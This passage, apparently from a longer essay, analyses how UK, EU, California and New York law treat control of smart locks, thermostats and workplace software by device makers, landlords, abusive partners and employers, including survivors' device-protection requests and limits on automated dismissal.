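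The 30-second wait would annoy a resident who had forgotten her key and asked a friend to unlock the door remotely. It would also do little to protect a tenant who slept through the chime. In a rented flat, the landlord should therefore have no remote account. He could keep a spare key for emergencies, and the tenant could give a plumber a code that worked for one morning.

The thermostat would have let Xcel's customers turn the cooling back up, and it would limit what a language-model agent could do after reading a malicious calendar invitation. But it can't resolve a disagreement between two people who can both use the dial. If one is afraid of the other, the person who is feared will probably choose the temperature.

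## What the law requires of device makers, landlords and employers

No general product law requires manufacturers to let everyone in a home override its smart lock or thermostat. European and British rules on connected products mostly protect users from outsiders. Other laws limit what abusive partners, landlords and employers can do, so an occupant's rights depend largely on who controls the devices.

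### Security duties for device makers

Britain's product-security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers of connected consumer products may not give every unit the same default password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the rules set no minimum period for updates, so a maker can meet that requirement by stating that it will supply them for only six months.

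The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of most connected products sold in the EU to meet a list of security requirements from 11 December 2027, and to fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product. That period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes European Commission guidance that five years is "a floor, not a default". A front-door lock can last 20 years, so its maker would find it hard to justify ending fixes after five.

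National authorities will enforce the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list of "important" products that need stricter checks includes smart locks, security cameras and home voice assistants, but not thermostats.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty covers products already in people's homes. The Act's other duties don't apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, so the owner of a smart lock bought in 2026 could use it for a decade without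 the Act entitling them to any updates.

Some of the requirements would help occupants with more than security. Where feasible, makers must supply security fixes separately from changes to a product's features. Someone whose lock began relocking sooner after an update might then have been able to install the security fix and postpone the other changes. Products must also protect their "essential and basic functions", even after an incident. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a heated bed stay adjustable when a remote server fails. But it applies only where relevant, which depends partly on the maker's own risk assessment.

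Other requirements assume that the user in charge is trustworthy. A product must protect its commands from changes the user has not authorised, but this does not stop an abusive administrator, who can authorise the changes himself. The product must also record relevant activity but let the user opt out, so he may be able to turn off the log that would expose him.

A maker that is closing down must warn its users if the closure will leave it unable to comply with the Act. The Act does not clearly require anyone to keep the servers running afterwards.

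### A right to the data, but not to the dial

The European Union's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Carette's *The EU Data Act Now Applies*. Device makers must also design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Each EU country chooses the authority that enforces the Act.

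The Act's explanatory text counts both owners and renters as users. If several people typically use a product, the maker should allow separate accounts where relevant, or let them share one. Users should be able to get their data through a simple request that the maker does not have to review.

A woman who wakes in a cold bedroom might use this right to find out when the thermostat's setting changed. She would first have to show that she counts as a user, which is easier for a tenant named on the lease than for a guest. The explanatory text also refers to giving each user the data "they generate", and it's unclear whether that includes a command her partner sent from his phone. If the thermostat never stored or transmitted a history of its settings, the Act doesn't require its maker to start keeping one.

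Even with a complete history, she would still be cold, because none of these three laws gives an occupant a right to an override. EU product-safety law fills part of the gap, since it covers dangers that the Cyber Resilience Act does not. An authority could act against a thermostat that left people dangerously cold, but the authority would decide whether to do so, not the occupant.

A general right to overrule every device would be hard to write for homes where people disagree, but lawmakers could create narrower rights. American fire codes already give occupants an override for getting out by specifying what a door must do, regardless of who owns it. A similar rule could require that anyone in a room be able to turn the heating on by hand.

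### Ending an abuser's access

American law dealt with phones first. The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 gives mobile companies two business days to separate a survivor's line from a contract shared with an abuser, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Act helps survivors keep their phones private but doesn't cover home devices such as thermostats. California's separate law on remote services in cars doesn't cover homes either.

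The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) extends the idea to connected devices such as locks, lights and cameras. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. A survivor sends the company that manages the account a "device protection request", which must:

1. show that the person has committed or allegedly committed abuse, for example with a restraining order, a police report or a signed statement from a social worker or victim services provider;
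2. show that she has exclusive legal possession or control of the device;
3. identify the device;
4. name the person whose access she wants to end.

The survivor does not need to show that the abuser was convicted, and the company may not charge her a fee or ask the abuser's permission. It also may not tell him that she has ended his access, though he might work that out when his app stops responding. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* asks for the same four things and directs survivors to Amazon's device support page to start the request.

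The statute lets a company tell the survivor how to reset the device instead of disabling the abuser's access within two business days, as Local News Matters reports it must. The reset has to remove every account and work without a password for anyone who is next to the device. If the product has no such reset, the company must disable the abuser's access itself. A reset can be faster than waiting for a company to assess documents, especially if the survivor would otherwise send them on a Friday and wait until Tuesday. But it may erase the history she needs as evidence.

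The second requirement excludes many of the people who need help. A woman who still lives with her abuser will rarely have exclusive possession of the thermostat, and a couple who bought a doorbell together may have to wait for a court to decide who keeps it. There is a good reason for this requirement, since without it an abuser could pose as the victim and have his partner removed. The law also does not cover devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports.

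It also exempts any company subject to the federal phone law or California's car law. Read literally, this would exempt a mobile company that also sold home cameras from the rules on those cameras, even though the phone law doesn't cover them. A court might read the exemption more narrowly.

Survivors and public prosecutors can sue over violations. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and a survivor who brings the case keeps the money. An abuser who continues to use access after the company has ended it is also liable.

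Courts can also act against the abuser directly. California's restraining orders can forbid him to disturb a partner's peace through connected devices, and state law lists depriving someone of basic necessities as an example of coercive control. New York's orders of protection can forbid him to remotely control devices that affect her home. These orders don't depend on who owns the device, but they don't disable his login. If he violates an order, she may have to prove that he sent the command, which victims often can't do.

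### Landlords and remote lockouts

American landlords generally need a court order to evict a tenant. California forbids landlords to force tenants out by changing the locks or using any similar method, or by cutting off services such as heat. Tenants can claim their losses plus up to $100 a day, with a minimum of $250. New York State makes it a crime to evict people without a court order if they have a lease or have lived in the home for 30 days. The ban covers changing a lock without supplying a key, and any other conduct that prevents someone from lawfully living there. Unlawful eviction is also a crime in England, where local councils can prosecute it.

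These laws are older than most smart locks, but their wording is broad enough to cover a cancelled fob or phone key. A court would have little reason to distinguish between a landlord who locks a tenant out remotely and one who changes the lock in person.

A changed lock is obvious, but a landlord who cancels a credential can blame a software fault, so the lockout may be harder to prove. The residents of the New York State apartment complex with failing fobs could not easily have told a fault from a deliberate lockout. The lock's record would normally settle the question, but the landlord keeps that record.

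New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act, passed in 2021, regulates the data that electronic entry systems collect in apartment buildings. A landlord needs a tenant's consent to collect her data for the system, must generally delete entry data within 90 days and may not use it to harass or evict her. DOOR announced a remote-access device for landlords without giving a limit on how long they could keep entry records. In New York City, DOOR would have to design the device to meet the 90-day limit.

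The city's law also forbids landlords to make tenants use an electronic system to enter their own apartments. Tenants must therefore have another way in, which is closer to a right to an override than anything in the European product laws. The law's weak point is enforcement, because tenants can sue when someone unlawfully sells their data but have no equally clear claim if the landlord only tracks when they come home.

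### Employers in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. National authorities enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Smile-controlled doors like Canon's in Beijing might be legal in the EU, even though they look like what the ban is for. The Act's explanatory text excludes from the ban the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. An employer could argue that its camera only checks for a smile and infers nothing about mood.

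The Act also classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire or dismiss people, monitor their performance or assign tasks according to their behaviour. Employers will have to tell staff about these systems in advance and appoint competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, warehouse staff have to rely mainly on employment and data protection law, which the French regulator used against Amazon with mixed results.

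The EU's Platform Work Directive will give more specific protection to people who work through apps, such as food couriers. EU countries must put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026, and couriers in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for that protection. Under the rules, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. The rules cover self-employed couriers, but not staff in an ordinary shop or warehouse that uses similar software.

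### Toilet breaks and warehouse targets

Some US states regulate productivity quotas. California's quota law has applied to large warehouses since 2022. An employer must give each worker a written description of her quota and of what may happen if she misses it. The quota must leave her time to take her breaks and use the toilet, including a reasonable time to walk there. If she believes it doesn't, she can ask for her speed data from the previous 90 days. The state's Labor Commissioner enforces the law, and workers can also ask a court to order an employer to stop a violation. New York and several other states have similar laws.

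A worker would therefore have a strong argument that a ten-minute idle limit is unlawful if she were disciplined for exceeding it and the walk to the toilet and back used up most of it. But the law sets no maximum pace of work, so an employer that allows for every break can still demand an exhausting pace between breaks.

### California's rule on dismissals

Unions wanted a broader rule about decisions made by software. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first attempt, the No Robo Bosses Act, which business groups had opposed, Law360 reports. According to HR Dive, he said he shared the concern behind the bill but objected that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

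The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, tried again in 2026. In a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". Newsom signed the new bill on 30 September.

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text reproduced in *SB 947* (2026) by the legislation tracker GovBuddy. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate or misleading. The employee must get a written notice with a human contact, and can ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

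Drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the unions' side gave up several protections. An earlier version covered independent contractors, so it would have helped drivers cut off by an app. It also would have given workers a copy of 12 months of their data, and at one stage the bill let them sue for damages. The final law covers only employees, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it.

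The change to the human review may be the most damaging. The draft required an "independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the result. Suppose a scanner recorded ten minutes of idle time while a worker was clearing a blocked aisle. A reviewer who checks the scanner's data will find the same ten minutes. Employers can fairly object that a separate investigation into every written warning would be slow and expensive, but requiring the reviewer to ask the worker what happened would have been a better compromise.

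The penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that dismissed 40 people without a proper review might pay $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Once prosecutors show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it complied with the law or did not rely mainly on the system.

The new law would probably not have saved the job of the employee at Andon Market in San Francisco, because people at the company had reviewed the AI manager's recommendation and 17 late arrivals would have been easy to corroborate. If the company had relied mainly on the recommendation, the employee would have received a notice and could have asked what data the AI manager had used. The law's review and notice rules apply only to discipline and dismissal, so an employer can still let software set the pace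 of work or cut someone's shifts without a human review, unless the cut is a punishment. In any decision, employers may not use an automated system to break labour, safety or civil rights laws, to infer a protected characteristic such as religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

### A rented flat with one login

Suppose a woman and her partner are both on the lease for a flat. The landlord controls the front-door lock and the heating through an app. He has given her partner a login for both, but she has only a door code. The thermostat shows the temperature but has no dial. Her rights depend on what goes wrong and where the flat is.

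| What happens | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord cancels her code to make her leave | Illegal without a court order. She can claim damages. | Illegal without a court order, and a crime. |
| The landlord turns off the heating | Illegal if he means to force her out. | Illegal in the cold season if the flat falls below the city's minimum temperatures. |
| The landlord studies when she comes home | General privacy law may help. | He may not use the records to harass or evict her. |
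| Her partner turns the heating down from his phone | A restraining order can forbid it. She may be able to end his access. | An order of protection can forbid it, but his login still works. |
| A server fails and the lock rejects her code | No specific right to another way in. | The landlord must offer a way in that isn't electronic. |
| She wants to set the temperature herself | No right. | No right. |

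A tenant's remedies are strongest when the landlord deliberately forces her out. Even then, a claim for damages won't get her back inside that night, so she may need the police or an emergency court order.

New York City's heating rule works better than a test of the landlord's motives because anyone with a thermometer can check it. From October to May, landlords must keep flats at 68°F (20°C) or more during the day if it's below 55°F (13°C) outside, and at 62°F (17°C) or more at night. The rule applies whether the flat is cold because of a cruel landlord, a faulty sensor or an energy-saving program.

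Cutting off her partner's access is harder. While he lives there, she can't show that she alone controls the thermostat, so California's device law doesn't help her. If a court orders him to leave, the order may be enough proof, but the company could object that the thermostat still belongs to the landlord. She might do better to send the request to the landlord. The California Legislature defined an account manager as anyone who provides an account and has authority over who can use it, which seems to describe the landlord. The landlord would then have two business days to remove her partner or explain how to reset the thermostat. A reset would delete the landlord's account too, so the landlord would have a good reason to remove her partner instead.

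In the EU, she could also try to use the Data Act to get the heating records. They might show that the temperature fell whenever she was home alone, which would help her in court.

None of these rules gives an occupant the right to turn up the heating. In New York City, a landlord can keep a flat at exactly 68°F all day and give nobody else control of the thermostat without breaking any of them. An occupant who has a fever and wants the flat warmer has to ask whoever controls the thermostat, whether that is the landlord or a partner who has the login.
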